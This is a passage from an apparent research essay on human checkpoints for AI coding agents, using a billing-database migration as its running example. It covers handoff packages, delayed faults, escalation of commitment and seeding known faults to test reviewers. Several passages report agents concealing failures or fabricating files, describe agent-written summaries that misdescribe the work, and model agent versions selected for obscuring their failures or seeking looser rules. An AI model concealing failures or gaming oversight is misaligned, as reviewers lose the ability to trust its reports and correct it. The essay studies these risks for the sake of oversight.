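If the agent writes the whole package, its summary may misdescribe the work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines descriptions that don't match the code. This doesn't seem to be usual, since *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* found that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes. However, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing single commits but worse at summarising a whole pull request. This weakness matters at a handoff, where the engineer needs a summary of five hours of work.

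Both comparisons measure how similar the description is to the change. A summary can score well on similarity and still omit the most important line.

An agent's report may conceal a failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles did this, for example by using a different source from the one they were supposed to use or by fabricating files. Training that rewards agents for winning approval could make such reports more persuasive. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions.

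That comparison won't expose a mistake the agent doesn't recognise as one. "All amounts are stored to two decimal places" accurately describes the faulty billing design. If the same agent writes a test, the test may well check for two decimals and pass. Shi and DiFranzo warn that one system can act and also supply the explanation and validation that justify the action. Only four of their 63 sources made clear that the check was independent of the system that had acted.

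Some participants in the 36-person study had the agent write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues think this can help, but only if the person understands what the tests cover and leave out.

The old system's invoices from last month are a better source for the billing company. The agent had no part in producing them, so they can't contain its mistake about decimals. The company can also write the new system's requirements before the agent starts, or have someone other than the agent write the script that compares the two databases. This takes time, but the company can rerun the script at every later handoff.

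### Two packages for the same design

Suppose the agent has just finished episode 2, the database design with the two-decimal fault. The engineer could receive either of these packages:

| Part | Poor package | Good package |
|---|---|---|
| Request as understood | Design the new database | Design a database that will produce the same invoices as the old one |
| Assumptions | None listed | Closed accounts stay in the main tables |
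| Changes since the last approval | All 600 fields have a place | 12 fields differ in type or precision from the approved inventory, including unit price, from four decimals to two |
| Evidence | A diagram of the new tables | A company script's list of old prices that the new fields would alter, such as $0.1234, which becomes $0.12 |
| Checks not run | "All tests pass" | No invoice has been calculated with the new fields |
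| Effects that rejection cannot undo | Not mentioned | None so far, but the lost decimals will be hard to recover after the old database is shut down |
| Decision needed | "Approve?" | Keep two decimals, restore four, or ask the finance team |

Nothing in the poor package is false, but it gives the engineer no reason to open the field definitions, where the fault is.

The good package shows the fault in the third row and its effect in the fourth. A customer who used 1,000 units at $0.1234 should pay $123.40 but would pay $120.00 under the new design. Putting the old and new prices side by side helps. In the 36-person study, participants produced evidence of a silent defect in 35 cases, and in five of them they looked at the evidence but didn't see what it meant.

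The agent's list of assumptions doesn't help even in the good package, because it omits the decimals. The engineer learns about them from the comparison script. Without that script, and if the agent had filled in all seven parts itself, she might have missed the fault in the longer package just as she could in the short one, and might have approved it with more confidence.

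## Consequences that appear after the review

Even with a good handoff package, an engineer can approve work that goes wrong later, because some of its effects haven't happened yet when she reviews it. The billing migration could have three kinds of delayed consequences.

A dormant fault has no effect until a particular condition occurs. Suppose one of the new billing programs sends each charge to a payment company and waits for the reply with no time limit. In every test, the reply comes within a second. In November the payment company stops responding, the program waits forever, and half the customers get no invoice.

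Other effects add up over episodes that are each acceptable alone. For example, an agent might add a few lines to the function that calculates invoices in every episode to handle one more special price. The engineer approves each addition because it is small and correct. After a year, nobody can change one price without breaking another.

Some effects also fall on people or systems outside the reviewer's view. For example, the new system might put a hyphen in its invoice numbers, which one customer's accounting software rejects. The customer pays late and gets an undeserved reminder. The rejection happens on the customer's computers, so the engineer finds out only if a complaint reaches her.

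### Why timing helps so little

Suppose the agent causes delayed effects at random moments during an episode of L hours, and each effect surfaces after a random delay that averages T hours. If an effect is equally likely to surface in any hour, however long it has already waited, then one caused s hours before the handoff has surfaced by then with probability 1 − e^(−s/T). Averaging this over the whole episode gives the share of effects that are visible at the checkpoint:

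1 − (T/L)(1 − e^(−L/T))

With an average delay of 200 hours, or a little over eight days, the shares are:

| Episode length | Visible at the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.2% |
| 10 hours | 2.5% |
| 20 hours | 4.8% |
| 40 hours | 9.4% |

For short episodes, the share of effects visible at the handoff is roughly L/2T, so doubling the episode's length still leaves the share very small. The engineer would need an episode of about 320 hours, eight times the length of the whole migration, to see half of the effects at the handoff, and by then the agent would have built a great deal on its mistakes.

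The formula gives overly optimistic results for faults that take effect only on a certain date. A mistake in the year-end invoices, for example, can't show up in March. But the formula covers only effects, and their causes may be visible much earlier. The missing time limit is already in the code at the fourth handoff, where the engineer could notice it.

### Fixes and security flaws

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one. They checked candidate repairs with an AI model whose judgements agreed with people's about as well as two people agreed with each other. Within 30 days, 3.68% of 2,012 merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 by people. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval from 1.10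 to 2.39.

Half of the fixes in those 30 days came in the first week. If delays followed the pattern assumed above, the average delay would be about 11 days, or 270 hours, so 200 hours is not an extreme assumption. The true average is probably longer, since the researchers didn't count fixes that took more than 30 days.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked the lines added to 182 public repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later change altered or removed them. By 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people. After adjusting for repository and file type, they found that agents' lines had a 51% higher rate of bug fixing, though the 95% interval runs from 6% to 116%. The gap opened in the first few weeks and then stayed about the same.

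This result depends on deciding which later changes were bug fixes. Xia and Miller sorted changes mainly by file types and by words in their descriptions, and used a language model for unclear cases. One of them labelled 100 changes by hand, and those labels closely matched the method's. But Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the analysis on other data and found that the higher rate of corrective work depended on the classification method. In their tests, keyword rules matched human labels much less closely than language models did.

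Xia and Miller also found that agents introduced serious security warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line of code. A scanner produced these warnings from the code as it stood when each change was made, so the billing company could catch such flaws at each handoff by running the same scanner.

The same is true of many faults in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which covers 302,579 AI-written commits in 6,299 repositories. The researchers ran code-checking tools on each file before and after the change, then looked for the new problems in the latest version of the project. Of the 464,900 problems they tracked, 22.7% remained. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old, so it didn't appear to shrink with age. However, each age group contained different problems, so the comparison doesn't follow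 a single group over time.

Liu and colleagues did not compare the agents' code with human-written code, and nearly nine in ten of the problems they found were matters of style or structure. Some, though, were dormant faults. In December 2024, the coding agent Devin added a web request without a time limit to one project, and the request was still there when the researchers checked. Like the billing program, it can wait forever if the server stops responding.

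Other faults appear only when software runs for a long time. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, ran four AI-generated applications under load for 50 hours. As they ran, all four used more memory and responded more slowly. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) reports that some human-written systems degraded as much or more, but those systems weren't exact equivalents, so the comparison can't show whether AI-written software is worse. A problem that takes 50 hours to appear won't be visible after a five-hour episode unless somebody speeds up the test.

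### How long the code lasts

If agents' code caused much delayed trouble, people might rewrite it sooner, but the evidence that they do is weak. Xia and Miller found an 11% higher rate of change for agents' lines, with a 95% interval from 15% lower to 45% higher. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study from the same group as *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found that agents' lines lasted longer than people's in the same repositories when every pull request counted equally. When the analysis weighted every line equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominated the result and the difference was no longer significant.

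Rahman, Begoug and Shihab then analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Almost none of the analyses showed faster rewriting for agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed faster rewriting, but only three still did after the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together.

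These null results don't rule out delayed harm, because a faulty line of code can stay unchanged until it causes a problem. For example, nobody fixes the missing time limit until the payment company fails. A rewrite doesn't always indicate a fault either, since developers may change good code to add a feature customers want.

### Small additions that pile up

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested accumulation directly in *SlopCodeBench*. They gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each in three to eight stages. After the first stage, the agent had to extend its own code to meet requirements it hadn't seen before. The researchers measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten separate paths through them.

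Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written projects. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, an average of 29 lines per addition. A reviewer who saw only the latest addition would have had little reason to object. Three OpenAI models told to avoid bloated code all started with better code, but only one had improved by the last stage.

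How much this harms later work is less clear. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Ruwei Pan (2026) ran 1,996 maintenance tasks twice, once starting from developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. Most of the loss came from earlier tests that the inherited code already failed, not from code that was harder to change. An engineer can find these failures at a handoff by rerunning every earlier test.

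*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) concludes that agents' code creates maintenance work that compounds as others build on it. Its experiments use chains of only two pull requests, so they provide little evidence of what happens by the eighth episode. In the 33 tasks covered by *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), cleaner code did not affect whether agents finished, but it did reduce their footprint.

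The best experiment with human maintainers, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), found no effect of AI assistance on later work. Its 151 participants were nearly all professionals. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and new developers, assigned at random, then extended that code without AI. The new developers took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the first developers had used AI. But the experiment ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and tested only one round of later changes, which is not enough for small additions to accumulate.

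All these studies examine code, and so does the one in which He and colleagues found flat reversal rates. None of them would count an invoice that a customer's software rejected. Studies of repositories therefore can't show how common harm is outside the reviewer's view.

### Bringing the consequences forward

The engineer can try to forecast effects from causes already present, but general warning signs won't help her much. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' pull requests that later needed a fix with those that didn't, using four signals visible at merging. The two groups looked nearly the same except in the number of commits. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

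She therefore has to base her forecast on what she knows about the business, such as which outside services can fail, which dates are special and who reads the invoices. Once she has thought of a condition, she can often create it early, for example by running the billing programs against a payment service that never replies or by setting the test system's clock to 31 December. This shortens T, which changing the review schedule can't do. But she can't test against a customer's accounting software if she has never heard of it.

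A staged release can expose some of the problems she didn't think of. The company could move 100 of its 10,000 customers to the new system first, then another 1,000. If one customer in 1,000 has software that rejects the hyphen, the first 100 have only about a 10% chance of including at least one such customer. Among 1,000, the chance is 63%. Small stages limit the damage but often miss rare problems, and each stage has to last long enough for problems to appear. With an average delay of 200 hours, an effect present from the start of a one-week stage would have a 57% chance of surfacing before the stage ended.

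The change is easier to reverse if the company keeps the old database for a few months and copies every new record back to it. If invoices fail in November, the company can then return to the old system without losing recent orders. Running both systems costs money, and switching back can't recall payments or reminders already sent. Reversal also works poorly for the tangled invoice function, because restoring the simple version would remove a year of features.

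### Looking again later

A scheduled second review has a much better chance of seeing delayed effects than a longer episode. For effects caused at random during the 40 hours of agent work, the same formula with an added wait gives:

| When the engineer looks | Surfaced if the average delay is 200 hours | Surfaced if it is 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the 40 hours | 9% | 2% |
| One week later | 61% | 17% |
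| 30 days later | 98% | 52% |
| 90 days later | nearly 100% | 89% |

The engineer may not know about an effect that has already appeared somewhere, so she should probably begin the second review with customer complaints, late payments and failed billing runs before going back to the code. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for reviews of this kind, in which an organisation records how severe each defect was, how long it took to find and how much human or automated review the work had received. These records come too late to prevent the first harm, but they show which kinds of fault the ordinary checkpoints let through.

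To catch effects that add up, the engineer needs to compare the work with its state at the start of the project instead of its state at the last approval. She might limit how much the invoice function can grow in total and require the agent to reorganise it before adding more. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose could also help, because one audit can cover hundreds of commits or agent runs. If the people responsible couldn't explain the work without AI help, development would stop until they could. An engineer who had approved every addition to the invoice function might find that she could no longer explain how it works.

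### What to do with late results

Suppose the company traces the November failure to the programs the agent rewrote in episode 4. The failure is worth learning from, but if the developer lowers the agent's reward for episode 4, the agent's horizon extends to November, which MONA is meant to prevent. The agent could then gain from anything that affects what people believe in November, such as the wording of the incident report.

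The company can instead use the same information to change how people work. It can show the engineer the missing time limit so that she looks for similar faults, or require a time limit on every request to an outside service. Neither step changes the agent's reward for work it has already done, so neither gives the agent a reason to plan for November.

This separation can also survive, less obviously, when the developer trains the next agent on approvals given under the new rule. The engineer scores a piece of work x as A(x, R₁), where R₁ is the set of rules in force when she reviews it. Later results lead to new rules, R₂, and she scores the next project's work as A(x, R₂). The next agent learns to include time limits, so its training reflects the lesson of November. But she still settles each score at the handoff, under rules that existed before the work began. If training gives the agent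 no credit for how R₂ turned out, it has no incentive to influence R₂, and its horizon stays short.

The separation fails if the company rescores old work. Suppose it applies the new rule to the archived programs from episode 4, cuts their score from 0.9 to 0.4, and trains on the new score. The rule exists because of what those programs did in November, so their score now depends on their own outcome. To avoid this, the company could apply new rules only to new work, or rescore only projects whose results didn't influence the rule.

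It can also fail when the company chooses between agents. Suppose one version leaves its failures easy to trace. It averages 0.9 until the company tightens the rules in response, and 0.8 afterwards. Another version spends some effort obscuring its failures, so it averages only 0.85 at first, but the rules stay loose and it then averages 0.9. The second version's total is 1.75, against 1.7 for the first. A company that kept the version with the higher total would be selecting for concealment, even though no late result ever changed a score. It could guard against this by comparing the two versions on the same tasks under the same rules.

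An agent that already has a beyond-episode goal may want looser rules whether or not training rewards it for getting them, so the people who revise the rules shouldn't rely on its own account of what went wrong. Better rules might also help create such a goal. The more accurately the rules predict long-term results, the more the training resembles the method Carlsmith describes for teaching a model to care about those results.

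The separation seems to hold for the agent's incentives under fairly strict conditions, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the goals the agent learns. Researchers could test the part about incentives in a small environment. They could train one agent under fixed rules and another under rules they revise after seeing late results, then check whether the second agent gives up approval now to get easier rules later.

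## Why late-stage work is hard to reject

The billing company may learn from late results that an early design was wrong, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the work built on it. If the engineer notices the two-decimal fault at the second handoff or later, she can either reject the design and have the agent repeat episodes 2 to 8, or let the migration continue and have the fault repaired.

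Rejecting costs 35 hours of agent work whenever she does it. Continuing after k episodes costs the 40 − 5k hours still to do, plus r hours of repair. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

r > 5(k − 1)

| Handoff | Hours if she rejects | Hours if she continues | Rejecting is cheaper if the repair takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 30 + repair | 5 hours |
| 4 | 35 | 20 + repair | 15 hours |
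| 6 | 35 | 10 + repair | 25 hours |
| 7 | 35 | 5 + repair | 30 hours |

An engineer who keeps work at hour 35 that she would have sent back at hour 10 may be making no mistake. Suppose the work needs a 12-hour repair, and redoing it would take as long as it took the first time. Starting over is faster than repairing at the second handoff, 10 hours in, but slower at the seventh, 35 hours in. This comparison counts only the hours each option would still take, not the hours the agent has already worked.

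The repair may also take longer as more work depends on the fault. If each further episode adds two hours to the repair, because most of the work doesn't involve decimals, repairing soon becomes the better choice. If each episode adds seven hours, rejecting the work remains faster through the last episode.

In *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, Northcraft and Wolf (1984) make the general case with a model of a project's life cycle, in which money already spent changes the expected return on the remaining spending. For example, a company might start a 40-hour migration because it expects to save 50 hours of work. If the expected saving drops to 20 hours when five hours of migration work remain, the company should still finish, even though the project would not have been worth starting for that saving.

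Escalation of commitment means continuing a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. In the billing example, the repair would take 40 hours at the seventh handoff. The engineer would be escalating if she kept the design then because of the work already put into it.

### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the money to finish the project. Another group read that nothing had yet been invested and that an employee had suggested spending the company's last $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of the 60 students in this group agreed.

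Students in the second group might have expected a $1 million plane to be worse than a $10 million one, so Arkes and Blumer raised the price to $10 million for a third group. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. But the third group had a good reason to refuse, since it would have had to spend ten times as much as the first to get a plane. Neither comparison therefore isolates the effect of the money already spent.

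Past spending may also affect people's forecasts. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested answered 41% on average, compared with 34% among those who had not. Similarly, an engineer who wants to keep the agent's work might underestimate how many hours it will take to repair.

Some evidence comes from real purchases. Arkes and Blumer randomly gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. In the first half of the season, buyers who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, while those with a discount used about 3.3. Each group had only 17 to 19 people, and the difference was no longer significant in the second half of the season. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for a clearly better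 one. Of these participants, 23% kept the worse ticket. The researchers attribute about a third of the effect to people valuing things more once they own them.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more when they have already spent more money or time. However, pooling studies doesn't remove a flaw that many of them share. In several well-known ones, as in the radar plane study, the people who had spent the most were also the closest to finishing.

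### Being nearly finished

In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) gave 582 business students a scenario in which they had a $10 million budget to develop a material that would hide submarines from sonar. The researchers independently varied how much of the budget the students had spent and how much of the work was complete. On average, students put their likelihood of authorising the next $1 million at 60% when the project was 10% complete and 72% when it was 90% complete. The amount already spent had no significant effect on this answer.

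A second experiment, with 226 students and the radar plane, gave the same result:

| Already spent | Likelihood of authorising the next $1 million, 10% complete | Likelihood, 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million | 39% | 58% |

Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, found the same pattern among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students.

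Some of this preference is sensible, because a project that is 90% complete usually needs less money to finish. Conlon and Garland suggest that people may also come to want completion for its own sake, even when finishing no longer makes money. Their experiments can't show how much each reason contributes, because the students had no figures for what finishing would cost or earn.

The description "seven of eight episodes complete" can mislead the billing company. If the repair would take 40 hours, 45 hours of work remain, more than the whole migration was supposed to take. The handoff package could instead show the hours still needed under each choice.

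Decision makers may also be more willing to conceal negative information about a project as it nears completion, according to the three studies in *The Consequences of Completion*. An engineer who finds a fault in episode 7 may therefore be slower to tell her manager than in episode 2, even though the manager has less time left to act.

### Having approved it before

By the seventh handoff, the engineer has approved the faulty design and four later episodes that depend on it. To reject the design now, she has to admit that she missed the fault and let the agent do 25 hours of work on top of it. If she approves the work again, she can keep believing, or at least telling others, that the design was sound.

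*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested whether this kind of responsibility leads to escalation. In a business role-play, 240 students divided new funds between two parts of a company after seeing how an earlier investment had turned out. Some had chosen that investment themselves, and others were told that someone else had. Students put the most money into the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it was failing.

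Later attempts to repeat the result have been less convincing. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's task to a larger group and analysed the answers of 365 people. Participants put more money into the successful product, and it made no detectable difference who had chosen it. Unlike Staw, the researchers chose not to ask participants to justify their first decision in writing. Writing a justification may itself make people more committed, in which case an engineer who has to give a written reason for each approval is more like Staw's students. Białek and colleagues also list earlier attempts with conflicting results. Escalation appeared in simulated managerial decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

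Other experiments on responsibility also give mixed results. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar plane as another company's project, 64% of students (37 of 58) would have finished it, compared with 85% when students imagined running the company themselves. But responsibility made no significant difference in Conlon and Garland's second experiment, where half the students had made the first investment and half were newly hired consultants. Almost no experiment on responsibility has used real consequences, according to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*. The evidence that people are reluctant to abandon nearly finished work therefore seems stronger than the evidence that they are defending their own past decisions.

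Repeated approval can also mislead an engineer who has no wish to defend herself. Suppose the design had a one-in-four chance of containing a fault, and each careful review would catch half of such faults. If she examined the design carefully at each of handoffs 2 to 6 and found nothing, the chance of a fault would fall to about 1%. If she examined it only at handoff 2, found nothing, and then checked only the newest work, the chance would still be about 14%. An engineer who counts five approvals as five examinations will be too quick to dismiss a strange invoice at the seventh handoff.

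She might also have a selfish reason to continue. *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers Project Evaluation Decisions* (Harrison and Harrell, 1993) found experimental support for the idea that, for people with private information and an incentive to shirk, continuing a failing project they are in charge of can be rational even when it is not rational for the organisation. If only the engineer knows about the decimals, and the company punishes people for faults they missed, saying nothing may be her best choice. The company can weaken that incentive by punishing people less for admitting a missed fault late than for concealing it.

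### Gates in product development

The way companies develop new products may be the nearest equivalent to a series of handoffs. Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, notes that companies typically evaluate a project at several review points, often called gates, where managers can end it before launch.

Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, asked managers to decide at each stage of a hypothetical project whether to continue. Some had an innovative product and others a modest improvement on an existing one. Managers with the innovative product were more committed to it, which often led them to keep investing after the project had begun to fail. In 2002 they reported that managers often persisted with struggling projects, particularly innovative ones, despite rising costs and poor forecasts.

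Schmidt and Calantone suspected that excitement about a new product makes managers reluctant to end it. But an innovative product may also bring larger rewards if it recovers, so some of their persistence could be reasonable. For the billing company, the experiments suggest that people may not stop a project even when the schedule gives them a chance to. An ambitious redesign of the database may be harder to reject than a plain copy of the old one, even if both have the same fault.

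### Deciding in advance when to stop

One remedy is to write the stopping rule before the work begins, when nobody has anything to defend. For example, the company could decide before episode 2 to send the design back if any new invoice differs from the old one by a cent or more, unless the repair would take fewer hours than the limit in the table above.

The limit has to rise with each handoff. A flat limit of ten hours would be right only at the third handoff. At the seventh, a reviewer using it would reject a design that needed 15 hours of repair, and the agent would then take 35 hours to finish work it could have finished in 20.

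The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the repair. If people who have invested in a project are too optimistic about it, the engineer may estimate a 35-hour repair at 25 hours and conclude that the rule allows her to continue. The company could ask somebody else for the estimate, or give the agent one attempt at the repair with a fixed time limit, such as five hours. If the invoices still differ after that, the company sends the design back. Without the limit of one attempt, the company could easily keep extending the repair by five hours at a time.

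A preset rule covers only the faults its writers thought of. Comparing invoices would expose the missing decimals, but it wouldn't reveal that the new database is too hard to maintain. The engineer would still have to make that judgement late in the project.

Other remedies have less support. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failed attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues to reproduce the effects of holding people accountable for how they decide or for the results. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had learned about sunk costs that semester did no better on a question about two ski trips on the same weekend. In the question, they had paid $100 for one trip and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more. About a third of the students in every group chose the $100 trip. This isn't strong evidence against training, because the question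 may not measure the effect of past spending. In another version, both trips were free and about half the students still chose the one worth $100, perhaps because they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

### Bringing in someone new

A reviewer who didn't approve episode 2 can reject later work without admitting a mistake of her own. In a study of a working organisation, Dunegan found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. Reducing the project's risk of failure, another common recommendation, did not reduce escalation.

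Evidence also comes from banks, which have to decide when to give up on a bad loan. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput followed a group of Californian banks and found that turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for loan losses and larger write-offs. This is more realistic than a role-play, but new managers benefit from writing off loans quickly because they can blame the losses on their predecessors and take credit for any recovery. A new reviewer at the billing company might similarly reject work that was worth repairing.

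FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether changing the responsible person reduces escalation, and classes its outcome as mixed. Conlon and Garland's consultants were in much the same position as a fresh reviewer, and they too were more willing to pay for a project that was 90% complete. It may therefore help to tell a new reviewer the remaining costs before the number of finished episodes.

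A new reviewer would also need about two hours at the seventh handoff to read the record of all 35 hours, on the earlier assumptions, compared with half an hour for the engineer who has followed the work. That seems worth doing once, just before the live switch, but not at every handoff. The engineer could still explain the design and the likely repairs, and leave the decision to the new reviewer.

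An AI model could read the record more cheaply and has no earlier approvals to defend, but its judgement may not be independent. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) investigates escalation of commitment in language models, and a model given the engineer's favourable notes may repeat her view.

### When redoing the work is cheap

No known study from 2025 or 2026 varies how much agent work people would have to discard and measures whether they reject it. The closest evidence comes from *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), which observed developers working with a coding agent. When the agent's code was wrong, the developers preferred refining it to starting over. They rejected only 10% of the agent's changes. One participant thought it would have been better to explain the task in more detail or go back to an earlier version.

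These developers may have been escalating or have correctly judged that a repair was quicker. The 10% also includes changes that had nothing wrong with them. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 agent-written fixes that developers had rejected, and found that the most common reasons concerned the fix's relevance. Because it covers only rejected fixes, it can't show whether developers kept others too long.

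Cheap agent work changes the threshold considerably. On the earlier assumptions, a 40-hour migration takes six hours of the engineer's time, or nine minutes for each hour of agent work. If the agent's time were free, only hers would count, and the 30-hour threshold at the seventh handoff would become 4.5 hours of her time. The repair would take her 0.4 hours for each hour of work built on the fault, or about 11 hours in total. She should therefore reject the design, even though she might keep it if she were counting agent-hours.

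Using agents still takes money and time. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) lists tokens, subscriptions and waiting time, but argues that implementation can become quick and cheap enough to change how people allocate their effort. An engineer used to slow, expensive rewrites may keep repairing old work even when redoing it would be better.

She can also reduce the work a rejection causes by saving a copy of the project at every handoff. A copy from before episode 2 would let the agent start again without having to remove the faulty work. The tests and notes from the first attempt would still be useful. If they let the agent repeat episodes 2 to 7 in half the time, rejecting at the seventh handoff would take 20 hours instead of 35, and the threshold would fall from 30 hours to 15. By then, though, customers are using the new database, so going back also requires the old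 database to have a current copy of their records.

It is less clear whether people feel less attached to work that took them little effort. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student who had spent four months prompting an AI said that the result "doesn't feel like my work". That feeling may make the work easier to throw out. But the paper also suggests that students who no longer cared about a project had little reason to check the AI's code carefully. And even if the engineer feels no attachment to the agent's design, she still approved it.

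A low price doesn't always persuade people to replace something, either. Arkes and Blumer told students that a bankrupt competitor was offering to sell their printing company a press, 50% faster than its current one, for only $10,000. If the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students bought the press. If it had just spent the $200,000 on its current press, only 43 of 81 did. Some of those who refused wrote that they already had a good, new press. Similarly, an engineer may refuse a cheap second attempt because it would make the first one look like a waste.

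The company could avoid some of this by having the agent prepare two database designs from the start. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* describes an older engineering practice of keeping several candidates open and deciding late, which used to be limited by the cost of building them. Running episodes 2 and 3 twice would take ten more agent-hours and about an hour of extra review. The engineer could then choose between two designs without declaring a finished one a failure. This helps with the decimals only if the two designs handle them differently, so she would have to ask for one that keeps every field exactly as it was.

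## How to tell whether a checkpoint works

The billing company could give its engineer shorter episodes, better handoff packages and a preset stopping rule, and still not know whether her reviews catch anything. The approval log alone is not enough to find out, because the share of work she approves depends on how good the work is as well as on how well she reviews it.

Let p be the share of items that are faulty, d the detection rate, and f the share of sound items she rejects. The share of all items she rejects is then

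p·d + (1 − p)·f

Suppose 1% of 10,000 commands are faulty. One reviewer catches every faulty command but also rejects 2% of the sound ones. Another rejects 3% of all commands at random, without reading them.

| Reviewer | Faulty commands rejected, of 100 | Sound commands rejected, of 9,900 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 198 | 97% |
| Blind | 3 | 297 | 97% |

Claude Code's users also approve 97% of action prompts, and that figure alone can't show which of these reviewers they resemble.

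The approval rate is more informative when faults are common. The engineer rejects every handoff in which she catches a fault, so d can't be higher than her rejection rate divided by p. If a quarter of the billing handoffs are faulty and she rejects only 5% of all handoffs, she catches at most a fifth of the faulty ones. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that she reviews well, because she may be rejecting sound work. The company also needs to know p to calculate this limit, but it learns about faults mainly from the reviewer it is trying to assess.

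### Planting known faults

A company can test a checkpoint by planting faults in the review stream and counting how many the reviewer catches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends these seeded errors, which can be invented failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of near misses. For a past case, someone first works out the right verdict with plenty of time, and the company then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal load.

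In the billing migration, a colleague could copy the database design from episode 2, change the unit prices from four decimals to two, and update the rest of the handoff package to match. The engineer would receive this copy on her usual review screen. The harness would have to keep the copy out of the next episode even if she approved it. After her decision, it would show her the planted fault and give her the real design to review. If the company trains agents on her verdicts, it should exclude that verdict, or it would penalise the agent for a fault the colleague planted.

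To estimate a detection rate to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the company needs about this many seeds:

1.96² × d(1 − d) / m²

For a rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 seeded handoffs. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If one handoff in ten carried a seed, the company would need 960 handoffs, or 120 migrations. An engineer who reviewed nine handoffs a day would need about 107 working days. Pooling several reviewers' results is quicker, but it gives only their average rate.

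A much smaller test can expose a reviewer who isn't reading. A reviewer who catches half of all faults has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing ten planted faults in a row.

The company should also measure f, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seed. It can do this with handoffs that somebody has already checked thoroughly and found sound. Rearranging the first formula then gives the share of real work that is faulty:

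p = (rejection rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the engineer rejects 16% of real handoffs, catches 50% of the seeds and rejects 5% of sound work. Then about 24% of handoffs are faulty, and she approves half of those, or about 12% of all handoffs.

This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to catch as the planted ones. If the engineer catches only 30% of real faults, the same rejection rate implies that 44% of handoffs are faulty, and that 31% of all handoffs are faulty but approved. Planted faults that are too obvious therefore lead to overestimates of both the engineer's catch rate and the agent's reliability.

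Repeated seeds can mislead in the same way. Once the engineer has missed the two-decimal seed and seen the answer, she will look for decimals, so a second seed of that kind will mostly test her memory. Seeding also makes faults more common, which tends to make people better at finding them. Her detection rate may therefore fall if the company stops seeding.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used seeded errors. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. This gives screeners practice at finding rare threats and lets employers measure how many the screeners find. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

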